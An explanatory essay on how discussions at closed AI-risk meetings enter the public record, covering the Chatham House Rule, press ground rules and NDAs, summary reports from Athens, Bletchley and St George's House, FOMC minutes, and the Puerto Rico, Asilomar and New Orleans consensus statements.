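# How ideas from confidential AI risk meetings enter the public record

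## What participants in a closed meeting may repeat

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from accidents and deliberate misuse to people losing control of very capable systems. Much of the discussion takes place in closed meetings, such as workshops, retreats, summits and private dinners, which researchers, company staff, officials and funders attend by invitation and which leave no public recording or transcript. Everyone else learns what happened from accounts written afterwards, which may be a summary report without names, a joint statement, an essay by a participant, a news story or, years later, a book or evidence in a lawsuit. What these accounts include depends first on what the participants promised each other before they started talking.

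The best-known promise of this kind is the Chatham House Rule. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, a foreign-policy institute, devised it in 1927, and it is named after the institute's London home. The technology lawyer Kendra Albert describes the Rule as a default in certain parts of academia and civil society. Albert explains that people who work for a government or a corporation often cannot speak freely under their own names, and the Rule lets them take part. The same reason applies to AI meetings, since employees of the companies that build AI systems know a good deal that nobody else does.

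### The wording of the Rule

The Chatham House Rule is a single sentence. It can cover all or part of a meeting. Participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or "any other participant". Any group may adopt this wording, even if Chatham House is not involved in the event.

The institute refined the text in 1992 and again in 2002. The version on its website in 2001 (Chatham House, 2001) also prohibited participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at one of the institute's meetings. The current text has no such clause, so a participant can now write "at a workshop last month I heard that..." without breaking the Rule. The older version still circulates. *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from the Estonian defence and security centre ICDS, forbids participants to divulge that the information came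 from the meeting. Two people who agree to follow the Rule may therefore have different restrictions in mind.

The current wording of the Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat an argument or a figure from a meeting, publish it, or act on it at work without asking anyone. The Rule only prohibits revealing who attended and who spoke, so calling these meetings confidential, as people often do, overstates the protection. If a company tells the room about an unreleased product, the Rule does not stop participants from repeating that information.

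Participants may not reveal the speaker's name, the speaker's employer or the presence of anybody else. Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a handout for an industry conference, reproduces Chatham House's answers to common questions about the rule. According to these answers, participants should also do nothing that identifies a speaker implicitly, and they should not circulate the list of participants beyond the people on it. The answers allow that hosts sometimes have to name speakers to publicise a meeting, and some hosts of AI meetings do publish participant lists.

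The requirement to keep attendance secret is the part of the Rule that people most often get wrong. In *On the Chatham House Rule* (2018), the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant reports that a significant number of the people he asked at such events did not know about it. He also describes slips of his own. He forwarded a logistics email to his wife with every participant's address visible. After another event, he mentioned that "someone" had given a talk on a certain topic, and his listener recognized the speaker immediately, having seen the talk. Garrabrant would keep attendance secret only for people who ask, and he expects that few would. His evidence is one person's experience, but his reasoning is sound, because "I can't say" is a stranger answer when someone asks whether you know a particular person than when they ask what somebody said. He thinks that a promise so hard to keep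 makes people careless about the rest of the Rule.

Chatham House uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its meetings. Its *Code of conduct* tells organisers not to assume that everyone understands the Rule. They should settle at the outset whether it covers all or part of the meeting, record the agreement in writing, and read the Rule aloud or send it round beforehand. AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024) applied the Rule to some sessions and had others recorded for the public.

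### One remark under four regimes

Suppose Ruth Ansell, head of testing at a company named Larkfield (both invented), tells a closed workshop, "Our new model failed a safety test in March, and we released it in April anyway."

If the workshop runs under the Chatham House Rule, any guest may publish the substance of this, but may not mention Ansell or Larkfield or reveal that either was represented. Quoting the exact words is harder, because if Larkfield was the only company to release a model that April, the months identify it. A careful writer will leave them out. The published version then becomes something like "one company released a model that had failed a safety test", which leaves out the important detail that the gap was a month.

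Off the record is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, and Chatham House uses it when the Rule does not give enough protection. Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) defines it as information that cannot be published, even without the speaker's name. The agency still lets its reporters try to get the information on the record from other sources, so a journalist who heard Ansell's remark could start calling Larkfield's other employees that evening. The US State Department's ground rules for interviews with its officials are narrower, allowing the information to be used only to educate the reporter.

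If Ansell speaks on background, the journalist may publish her remark on conditions they negotiate. Background sources usually accept some description, so she would probably agree to one such as "a senior employee at an AI company". The Rule would not allow that description, since it forbids revealing even an affiliation. Associated Press journalists may use anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation. The failed test would qualify, but Ansell's private guess that the next model will be beyond anyone's control would not. Much of what people say at meetings on AI risk is opinion or speculation of this kind.

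The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* warns that other outlets may define these press terms differently, and definitions of "deep background" vary widely. Under the Associated Press definition, a reporter can use the information without any attribution. The State Department's rules let the reporter draw on it for understanding, with phrases such as "it has been learned", but also bar any information provided from appearing in the story. If a speaker says only "this is on deep background", the speaker and the reporter may understand the agreement differently. The Associated Press and the State Department both tell people to settle the terms before the conversation begins.

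A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that restricts the information itself. According to the British government's guidance *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015), it can cover what people say in meetings, and a good one limits the use of the information to a stated purpose. Three or five years is a common term, and nobody can enforce the agreement once the information is public. If the guests had signed an NDA with Larkfield, they could not repeat Ansell's remark to outsiders, even with every name removed. They also could not act on it at work unless the contract allowed that, and Larkfield could sue a guest who did either.

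The law limits what such a contract can do. Under a California statute, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from taking certain concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It adds that it is unclear exactly who belongs to this group, and that the statute applies only to employment contracts under Californian law. Ansell might well be protected if she had reasonable cause to think the failed test pointed to a catastrophic risk. A university researcher who heard her at the workshop and had signed Larkfield's NDA would not be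 protected, and the statute does not cover disclosures to newspapers by either of them.

### What happens to people who break the Rule

Chatham House can punish breaches of the Rule at its own events. Under the *Code of conduct*, senior staff first look for a quick remedy, such as a written apology, and may send a warning letter. In serious cases the chief executive can end a membership immediately, and the member has 21 working days to appeal. Non-members may no longer be welcome. The institute accepts no responsibility for breaches at events that others host, which include nearly every AI meeting that uses the Rule. Chatham House acknowledged in 2001 that, for organisations without sanctions, the Rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding".

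The penalty for breaking confidentiality at a typical workshop is a worse reputation and fewer invitations. That may be a serious deterrent in a field where the same few hundred people keep meeting. But it works only if the others can find out who talked, which is hard when someone speaks privately to a reporter.

English judges have had to consider whether a court could do more, though for meetings far more formal than a workshop. Richard Crossman sat in Harold Wilson's cabinet from 1964 to 1970 and openly kept a diary of what ministers said there. He died in 1974, before the diary was published. His literary executors went ahead with publication, and The Sunday Times began to print extracts although the Cabinet Secretary, the senior official who guards the cabinet's papers, would not accept an uncut version. The government asked the High Court to stop the newspaper and the book's publishers.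 The constitutional lawyer Colin Munro explains the government's difficulty in the University of London's *A Classic Case in Public Law* (2014). Ministers kept cabinet discussions secret by convention, and an expert witness told the court that a convention is an obligation "founded in conscience only", which is very close to "morally binding".

The government therefore added an argument from the law of confidence, which had mostly protected trade secrets. Outside contract, a claimant under that law normally has to show that the information was confidential, that the recipient obtained it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission and to the claimant's detriment. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that cabinet discussions could qualify. He included even a minister's account of his own opinions, because once one or two ministers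 have described their views, experienced observers can work out everybody else's. The wording of the Chatham House Rule does not settle whether speakers may later identify their own remarks, which leaves room for the same kind of inference.

Lord Widgery nevertheless refused to stop publication on 1 October 1975. He held that the duty of confidence lapses with time, and he could not believe that a volume about events some ten years old would inhibit discussion in the current cabinet. "A great inhibition has been removed," said Harold Evans, the editor of The Sunday Times, according to *Crossman Diaries* (1975), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. A government committee under Lord Radcliffe then recommended that former ministers submit their memoirs to the Cabinet Secretary for 15 years after the events, and the code of conduct for ministers now includes that rule.

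The publishers had won, but the reasoning was awkward for the press because an understanding among colleagues could now create a duty that a court would enforce. A decade later the government used the same law over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. In *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), the House of Lords found The Sunday Times in breach of confidence for its first serialised extract. A majority cleared The Observer and The Guardian, whose earlier articles had contained nothing damaging to the public interest.

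Neither case settles whether a workshop guest who names a speaker would be liable. The Rule lets guests use the information they hear, so a speaker who sued would presumably have to argue that the name itself was confidential and that disclosing it did harm. A claim under a signed NDA would be much simpler. The Crossman ruling suggests that people who wait to publish are in a stronger legal position, which helps explain why the frankest accounts of private meetings tend to come late.

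### Fidelity and attribution

The fidelity of an account of a meeting is easily confused with its attribution. Fidelity is how closely the account matches what was said in content, balance of views and context. Attribution identifies who made a statement, and may be full (a name), partial (a role or an affiliation) or absent.

Suppose that two other guests at the invented workshop told Ansell that the test she mentioned often raises false alarms. One account reads, "A participant described a company that released a model soon after it failed a safety test; others doubted that the test was reliable." This account has high fidelity and no attribution. Another reads, "Ruth Ansell of Larkfield admitted that her company ignores safety tests." This account has full and correct attribution but low fidelity, because Ansell did not admit that and the account omits the doubts about the test.

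A name and vivid detail do not guarantee that an account is accurate. John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, testified to the Senate's Watergate committee in 1973 about private conversations with the president. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote his recollection of Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to an aide to say that a million dollars was no problem. Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew of it, but his versions of particular conversations often failed to match tapes that later surfaced, even in their gist.

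Notes capture only part of a conversation. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) describes an experiment in which 21 pairs of people held one-on-one conversations and one member of each pair wrote notes immediately afterwards. The notes contained 24 percent of the conversation's "idea units", the smallest pieces of meaning that the researchers counted. Someone who takes notes during a workshop may well record more, but has many more speakers to follow. Some of what is missing from a published account was therefore probably lost before anyone considered confidentiality.

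How much of either property a reader can expect depends on how an account reaches the public. The table shows the usual pattern for each route, though every row has exceptions. A rapporteur is the person who takes notes at a meeting and drafts its report.

| Route | Who writes | Who approves | How soon | Names given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary report | Rapporteur or the host's staff | The host, sometimes after participants comment | Weeks to months | Not beside remarks |
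| Joint statement | A small drafting group | Everyone who signs or agrees to it | The same day to several months | Signatories, but not who argued for what |
| Participant's own writing | One person who attended | Often nobody else; sometimes an employer or the host | Days to decades | The author; other people less often |
| News report | A journalist | An editor | Hours to months | Some names, some descriptions by role |
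| Book or court evidence | An author, or witnesses and lawyers | A publisher; in court, a judge rules on what to admit | Usually years | Usually |

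## Summary reports that leave out the speakers' names

The host of a closed meeting on AI risk often publishes a summary report that describes the discussion without saying who said what. The Chatham House Rule is the reason the speakers' names are missing, but it does not govern the rest of the text. Someone who usually works for the host decides which remarks to keep, how to word them and how much support to claim for each.

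### From the room to the published report

On 4 December 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, held the seventh Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) names 14 of the event's speakers, but the reports on the afternoon's two closed sessions for invited experts name none. One session dealt with "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments should ban, and the other with serious AI incidents.

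The host first influenced the discussion through the question it posed. The Future Society had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign that September. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the red-lines session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries and encouraged them to identify AI risks that nobody should ever permit. An expert who opposed red lines could say so only by disputing the session's premise.

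The organisers then transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the text using a software platform called deliberAIde. A transcript preserves far more than notes do, so there is far more to cut. A group that talks for two hours at 150 words a minute produces 18,000 words. The 76 experts worked in several groups, and the report has 22 pages. The report gives one criterion for the ideas it kept, that they "gathered notable support", but does not specify how much support counted as notable.

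Drafters can also add material from after the meeting. The section "Red lines discussed by participants" mentions that the European Commission has recently opened an investigation into AI-generated sexual deepfakes, and links to a Commission press release from 2026. The experts met in December 2025, so they cannot have discussed the investigation.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which covers the other session, with 36 experts, makes it even harder to separate the guests' opinions from the host's. Under a heading about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive, it gives both camps' arguments and then recommends a precautionary approach. Another recommendation, that AI companies adopt a formal policy for preventing major accidents, links to The Future Society's own paper on the subject. Some guests may well have argued for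 both recommendations, but a reader cannot tell. The two reports do include objections, such as the worry that broad restrictions meant to protect children could violate children's right to free expression.

Other hosts appoint a rapporteur, who groups the remarks by theme and turns them into prose. St George's House's *AI*, the report of a two-day consultation in October 2023 at a conference centre in Windsor Castle, lists Katharine Scarfe-Beckett as rapporteur among the 34 people present. Four working groups discussed misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and regulation, and the report gives each group's outputs. If groups like these meet at the same time, a single rapporteur has to rely on what each group reports back. The text uses "we" throughout. Sometimes "we" seems to mean everybody, and sometimes it means one working group of perhaps eight people, as when "we" conclude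 that human dignity depends closely on meaningful work.

The British government worked much faster at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park two weeks later. Eight roundtables met on 1 November 2023, and the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarised them all the same day. According to its preamble, officials discussed the points with each roundtable's chair. These hosts mention no other check by anyone outside the drafting team. None reports sending participants a draft, although some may have done so.

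Two more hosts published summaries without naming the drafter. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held a workshop on future AI risks in October 2022, and its staff published notes of the discussion. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a readout of a workshop it ran in Singapore in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes the testing of AI systems.

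| Meeting | People present | Author of the summary | How it describes agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD workshop, October 2022 | 20 | Not stated | "Participants agreed", "experts agreed" |
| St George's House consultation, October 2023 | 34 | A named rapporteur | "We", "broad agreement" |
| Bletchley roundtables, November 2023 | Not stated | UK government, after discussion with the chairs | Mostly not at all |
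| Concordia AI and AI Verify workshop, December 2024 | Over 20 | Not stated | "Some common views" |
| Athens red-lines session, December 2025 | 76 | The Future Society | No "full consensus", later "strong consensus" |

### Who was invited and what they could discuss

The choice of participants can matter more than any later choice about what to report. According to the OECD notes, "participants agreed" that AI could produce critical risks, potentially including existential ones (risks to the survival of humanity), and that governments should pay attention to them. It was striking for an intergovernmental organisation to publish this in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

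An annex lists twenty participants: eleven outside experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a philanthropic adviser, and nine OECD staff. Read literally, "participants agreed" includes the OECD staff. The notes also use "experts" and "discussants", with no explanation of whether these words refer to different people. According to a line under the list, the experts were "focused on the long-term risks from AI systems" and future workshops would seek broader input. People who study a danger will usually agree that it deserves attention, so the experts' agreement does not show what AI researchers in general believed.

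The notes contain much advice that suited the host, the OECD. The experts thought that the OECD could act as a neutral authority on AI risk, cited several of its projects as valuable, and wanted it and other organisations to seek more funding for such work. They may have been sincere, but the OECD decided how much space to give this advice in the five-page document.

By contrast, the second sentence of the St George's House report says that the framework for discussion "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias. The report ends by describing "broad agreement" across the four working groups that short-term risks are important and deserve immediate focus. Since the organisers had excluded the main long-term risk, this agreement was not based on a comparison of short-term and long-term risks.

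The report states that human misuse of AI is a greater existential risk than the possible emergence of an independent machine intelligence that nobody controls. It gives no argument for this ranking, and none of the working groups had the comparison as its topic. Perhaps the guests returned to the subject over dinner, or perhaps the rapporteur was summarising the mood of the meeting.

St George's House disclosed early in the report what the organisers had left off the agenda, so a careful reader of the whole report can allow for the omission. But the report ends with an unedited ChatGPT summary that keeps the emphasis on short-term risks and leaves out the disclosure. Somebody who reads only the summary will conclude that the guests weighed all the risks and put the short-term ones first.

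A writer could therefore quote the report of one closed meeting for the view that existential risk deserves governments' attention, and the report of another, held a year later, for the view that short-term risks should come first. Both quotations would be accurate, but readers would learn little from them about how experts had changed their minds in between.

### How many people are "some participants"?

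Suppose 20 people attend a workshop and the host writes that "some participants" favoured a pause in training larger AI models. The phrase is accurate whether three people favoured the pause or nine did. Three people are 15 percent of the room and might all work for the same organisation, while nine are 45 percent, two short of a majority.

A summary can also hide how many people said nothing about a point. Two hours divided equally among 20 people gives each of them six minutes, so most guests will be silent on most points. If 3 people spoke in favour of a pause, 2 spoke against it and 15 did not mention it, "Some participants favoured a pause, while others disagreed" would be accurate but leave the opinion of three-quarters of the room unknown. "Participants agreed" sounds much stronger, but it may mean only that one person made a point and nobody objected before the discussion moved on.

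The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has dealt with this problem for decades. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has 19 participants at full strength, and its minutes describe how many held a view without naming them. *The FOMC meeting minutes* (Meade, Burk and Josselyn, 2015) reproduces a list of the words used for this, from largest to smallest: "all", "all but one", "almost all", "most", "many", "several", "few", "a couple" and "one". The words aren't tied to numbers, but anyone who knows the list can tell that a view held by "many" had more support than one held by "several".

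"Some" is not on that agreed scale, but it appears so often in the minutes that Meade and colleagues had to add it. The Federal Reserve's *The FOMC meeting minutes* (2017) counted 83 uses in the 2016 minutes, compared with 73 for "several" and 40 for "many".

The Fed researchers took phrases with no counting word, such as "participants judged", to mean near-unanimity. Reports on AI meetings have no such convention. When the Athens report says that "participants identified" a risk, anywhere from a handful of people to 76 could have done so.

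The Concordia AI readout rarely attributes views to participants. Its introduction mentions what they "recognized" and "noted", but the four sections on how to identify, measure, mitigate and monitor risks contain only one attributed view, that "some participants" wanted early warning systems for dangerous capabilities. The readout states everything else without attribution, including the claims that formal testing standards "may be premature at this stage" and that perceptions of AI risk around the world are "fundamentally compatible". The second claim would please anyone who hopes that China and Western countries will cooperate on AI safety. It may be what researchers from more than six countries concluded after a day together, or it may be what the hosts hoped they had concluded.

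The readout opens with a disclaimer that its contents are "some common views" and that readers should not assume the guests endorse all of them. This is fair to the guests, who did not sign anything and should not have to answer for every line. But some of the sentences had broad support and others did not, and the readout does not mark which. A government official who wants to cite the line about testing standards has no way to find out how many guests believed it.

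The Athens red-lines report also has a disclaimer, which states that the red lines and recommendations in its main section "do not represent full consensus". A later section describes "strong consensus" on independent testing of AI models before release and on a set of technical safeguards. These safeguards include cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records of what a developer has claimed about its system. The two statements are technically compatible because the disclaimer covers only the earlier section. But the experts worked in separate discussion groups, and The Future Society does not explain whether every group considered cryptographic commitments, a subject they were unlikely to raise unprompted. In its closing pages, the report states that the discussions "underscore growing global consensus" that some uses of AI are incompatible with human safety, but the views of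 76 people who accepted an invitation from a campaigner for red lines are weak evidence for that conclusion.

### A sentence from Bletchley Park

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the third Bletchley roundtable, which was about losing control of advanced AI. According to the summary, current models "do not present an existential risk", and it is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control. But the summary also says there is too little evidence to rule out that future AI could pose an existential threat, and that AI researchers are actively discussing the question.

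The fragment about current models has no speaker, no verb such as "argued", and no word to show how many people held the view. Adding "One minister said that", "Most of the table agreed that" or "In the chair's judgement" to the start would not contradict anything else in the document.

Broad agreement is quite plausible for the claim about current models. The first roundtable's summary lists GPT-4 and its equivalents as the latest systems, and in 2023 even researchers who feared human extinction mostly worried about later systems. Broad agreement is less plausible for the doubt about whether uncontrollable systems are possible at all, because some of the same researchers thought them likely. The passage moves from a reassurance to a warning, then to a remark that experts are still debating. This order suggests that the drafter had heard two camps and wanted both to accept the text. The chair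 may also have shaped it, since officials discussed the points with her and, as far as the preamble shows, with no one else at her table.

The passage is therefore good evidence of what the UK government was willing to publish as the outcome of the roundtable, after consulting the chair. It gives little support to a statement such as "experts at Bletchley agreed that AI is not an existential risk", which implies a vote that the passage doesn't report and leaves out the word "current", which referred to November 2023.

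The word "existential" can also confuse readers, because the summaries use it in two senses. According to the summary of the fourth roundtable, which discussed AI's effects on society, existing frontier AI poses risks that are "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A reader searching the document will therefore find one passage in which today's AI is an existential threat and another in which it is not. The passages do not conflict, because the first is about the survival of institutions and rights and the second is about the survival of humanity. But the summaries never explain this difference, and the two roundtables had different chairs and no reason to agree on a definition.

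The British government also published an overview of both days, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, so readers can compare two accounts by the same host. The overview describes the threat to democracy more mildly, reporting "suggestions" that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat". The verb is weaker, the threat is urgent instead of existential, and the claim is now attributed to unnamed people.

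The summary of Teo's roundtable also raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause", but the overview omits the pause. It lists eight of the "more ambitious policies" that participants wanted to return to at later summits, and the closest to a pause is a suggestion that developers might in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Perhaps too few people had supported a pause for it to deserve a place. But the overview openly includes points that are "a priority for the UK itself", so the government's preferences had some influence on what went in.

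The overview describes the support for each idea more carefully than the roundtable summaries do. "Multiple participants suggested" that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and "several attendees" raised election interference. Other proposals begin with "it was suggested", which does not reveal whether the speaker was a minister, a company executive or an academic.

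### What minutes leave out

Nobody outside the room can compare these summaries with what people said, because no transcript of the meetings is public. Readers can make that comparison for the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and, about five years later, a transcript that shows who said what.

Economists have used the transcripts to measure disagreement that does not appear in the votes. *Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) describes a meeting in May 1998 at which Cathy Minehan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argued for a tighter policy because of the risk of inflation, but then voted with the committee to leave interest rates unchanged. Only about 7 percent of votes between 1976 and 2018 were against the decision. Tsang and Yang trained a model to predict each member's vote from the member's words and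 the chair's. It gives each member a score from 0 (strong support) to 1 (substantial opposition). The average score is an index of how divided a meeting was, even if everyone voted yes. Tsang and Yang also produced a version of the index from the minutes.

Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, compared the disagreement recorded in the minutes with the disagreement in the transcripts. The correlation between them was 0.81 before late 1993, 0.66 afterwards, and only 0.45 for 2008 to 2018, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step. A one-point rise in the transcript index also went with a smaller rise in the minutes index, 0.55 points before late 1993 and 0.34 afterwards. Ortiz and Rodrigo conclude that the minutes now reflect a smaller share of the disagreement.

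These figures need some caution. The documents that served as minutes before 1993 were shorter and had a different format, so part of the change may come from the format. Meetings after 1993 also varied less, which tends to lower correlations. A model produced both indices from the text, and the formal language of minutes may be harder for it to interpret. Meade and colleagues found that the average length of the minutes roughly doubled between 2005 and 2014, to about 8,350 words, so even a long summary can be a weak guide to how divided a meeting was.

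Minutes nevertheless retain much more than a brief statement does. In *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for conflicting views on inflation in FOMC documents from 1994 to 2016. They found some in 82 percent of the transcripts but only 47 percent of the one-page statements that the committee issues right after a meeting. The comparison is slightly unequal, because the model scored the transcripts by speaker and the statements by sentence. They judged the minutes to be closer to the transcripts than to the statements.

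In 2006 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the committee that its statement was "closer to a consensus or median view", while the minutes were meant to convey the range of opinion around the table. The host of an AI workshop has to choose between these two approaches. The Athens reports, with their lists of objections, are mostly attempts to convey the range of opinion. The Concordia AI readout is closer to a statement, and if the Fed is any guide, there was a good deal more disagreement in Singapore than its two or three pages suggest. The FOMC also has experienced staff who write its minutes in a standard format, which most AI meetings do not have.

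### Does leaving out names make people franker?

Albert defends the Chatham House Rule on the grounds that it lets officials and company employees speak freely, and this is also the usual defence of leaving out names. The guests at St George's House seem to have valued the arrangement, since their report recommends more events "on neutral ground" for people who would not usually meet.

The FOMC accidentally ran something close to a test of this argument. In October 1993, its members learned that their transcripts, until then internal, would become public after five years. Ortiz and Rodrigo report that average disagreement, measured by the transcript index, fell from 0.43 before the announcement to 0.24 after it. Acosta (2015), in *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency*, used a different method and also found that members conformed more once they knew the public would read their words.

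That supports the hosts, although the fall in the index probably exaggerates the effect. Disagreement had been declining since the early 1980s, long before anybody mentioned publication. Tsang and Yang found that disagreement rises with inflation, which was much lower in the 1990s than at the start of the 1980s. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) found that the prospect of publication made members more conformist but also more disciplined, in that they prepared more for meetings, and their evidence suggests that the gain in discipline was the larger effect. People who make confident predictions about AI at a private dinner might also prepare more if they expected an audience.

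Disclosure after five years is also a milder threat than what a guest at an AI workshop may fear. An engineer who criticises her own company's safety tests could be in trouble the following week if her name came out. The case for keeping her anonymous is strong, probably stronger than the Fed's experience suggests.

But she has no such reason to object to numbers. A host could ask for a show of hands and print "11 of 20 favoured mandatory testing" without revealing how anyone voted, unless the result was very lopsided. A host could also print its own recommendations separately from its guests' ideas, and mark anything it added after the meeting. Counting would take a few minutes, and some hosts may worry that votes would turn a conversation into a negotiation. That is a reasonable objection to voting on everything, but not to counting hands on the two or three claims that outsiders are most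 likely to quote.

The Fed publishes a summary soon after each meeting and the full record later. The Future Society transcribed the Athens sessions, so it has the transcripts it would need to do the same, but its reports mention no plan to release them. It could hardly release them with names now, because the guests spoke on the understanding that nobody outside would learn who said what. A host that wanted readers to be able to compare the summary with the full record later would have to tell participants before they spoke, and some would then say less.

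## Declarations, principles and open letters issued after a meeting

Some closed meetings end with a consensus statement, a text that participants agree to issue or sign. Hosts usually call it a declaration, a set of principles or an open letter. Unlike a summary report, which describes the discussion without names, a consensus statement includes names. However, it may contain sentences that nobody said at the meeting and omit the subject that took up most of the time.

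The hosts usually write a draft before the meeting, sometimes after asking the guests for suggestions. At the meeting, the guests discuss the draft and propose changes. The hosts then measure support for each item with a vote or a survey, and may keep only the items that reach a threshold, such as 90 percent. They then publish the text and collect signatures, often from people who did not attend. Most hosts skip some of these steps, and they rarely explain which ones they took.

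The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has issued such texts for more than a decade. It has no connection to the similarly named Future Society, which hosts the Athens Roundtable.

### The Puerto Rico letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting excluded the media and followed "Chatham House Rules", meaning that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission. This is almost the reverse of the actual Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but protects the participants' identities. FLI kept the discussion private but published the speakers' names, files from many of their talks and a group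 photograph with a caption identifying everyone in it.

An open letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the letter on 11 January, six days after the guests left. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) summarised it as arguing that AI was progressing so rapidly that researchers should study how to make it robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

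The conference programme shows that the guests had discussed much harder questions. One three-hour session was about whether anyone would create human-level AI and, if so, when. Another was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", referring to the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly far surpass human abilities. A researcher who expected this within decades and one who thought it was fiction could both sign a letter in favour of more research. The letter is good evidence that they shared that aim, but it reveals almost nothing about what they said in those sessions.

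CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, listed over 70 signatories. They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who does not appear in the photograph from the meeting. So from the start, the list of signatories was a poor guide to who had attended.

### The 90 percent rule at Asilomar

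*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes the more elaborate method that FLI used two years later at a conference at Asilomar in California. The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps that they could turn into principles. In an interview with FLI, the philosopher Patrick Lin, one of the signatories, compared the result to a "meta-analysis" of other groups' proposals. The organisers surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, wrote new ones and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everybody on every version. At least 90 percent of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list.

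A threshold this high gives a small minority a veto. If exactly 100 people answered the survey, a principle could pass with ten opponents but not eleven. The result reliably shows what nearly everyone would accept, but it can leave out principles that most people wanted.

One of the principles states that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 of 100 guests supported this wording and 75 would also have supported an outright ban. Only the milder version would reach 90 percent, and readers of the final list would not learn that three-quarters of the guests would have supported a ban. Surveying several versions of a principle makes this more likely, because the version that the fewest people object to tends to be chosen.

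Another way to reach 90 percent agreement is to word a principle so that people can interpret it differently. The "Capability Caution" principle begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told FLI that this one "bothers me". He thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because he thought people should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Their disagreement is public only because FLI interviewed signatories and published a reservation along with the praise, which few hosts do.

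*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an essay on a University of Wisconsin website, makes a related complaint about the principle on respecting the civic processes that keep a society healthy. It argues that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principle reasonably.

Who votes matters as much as the threshold. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the Asilomar process left the public out and assumed that the people who develop a technology are best placed to set the terms for governing it. They trace the model to a 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, discussed the dangers of moving genes between organisms. Paul Berg, who organised it, later said it succeeded because it focused on plausible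 risks that technical experts could deal with. Participants at a follow-up 25 years later concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because opinions had become too polarised for consensus. Blue and Hogan are hostile to FLI's whole outlook, but this history supports their narrower point that agreement at such meetings depends on keeping the guest list and the agenda short.

### The New Orleans meeting and its declaration

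FLI's best-known recent text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, came from a meeting of a very different group in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. According to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article in The Verge, about 90 people attended under the Chatham House Rule, and nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. The attendee list remains private, although several people have since spoken publicly about being there.

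Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told The Verge that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies' size and funding had let their interests dominate other events. Excluding companies also made agreement much easier. If ten of the 90 seats had gone to company employees who voted against a proposal, it could have won at most 80 votes, or 89 percent, and would have failed the Asilomar test. Those employees would have had an obvious reason to block some of the principles FLI later published, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

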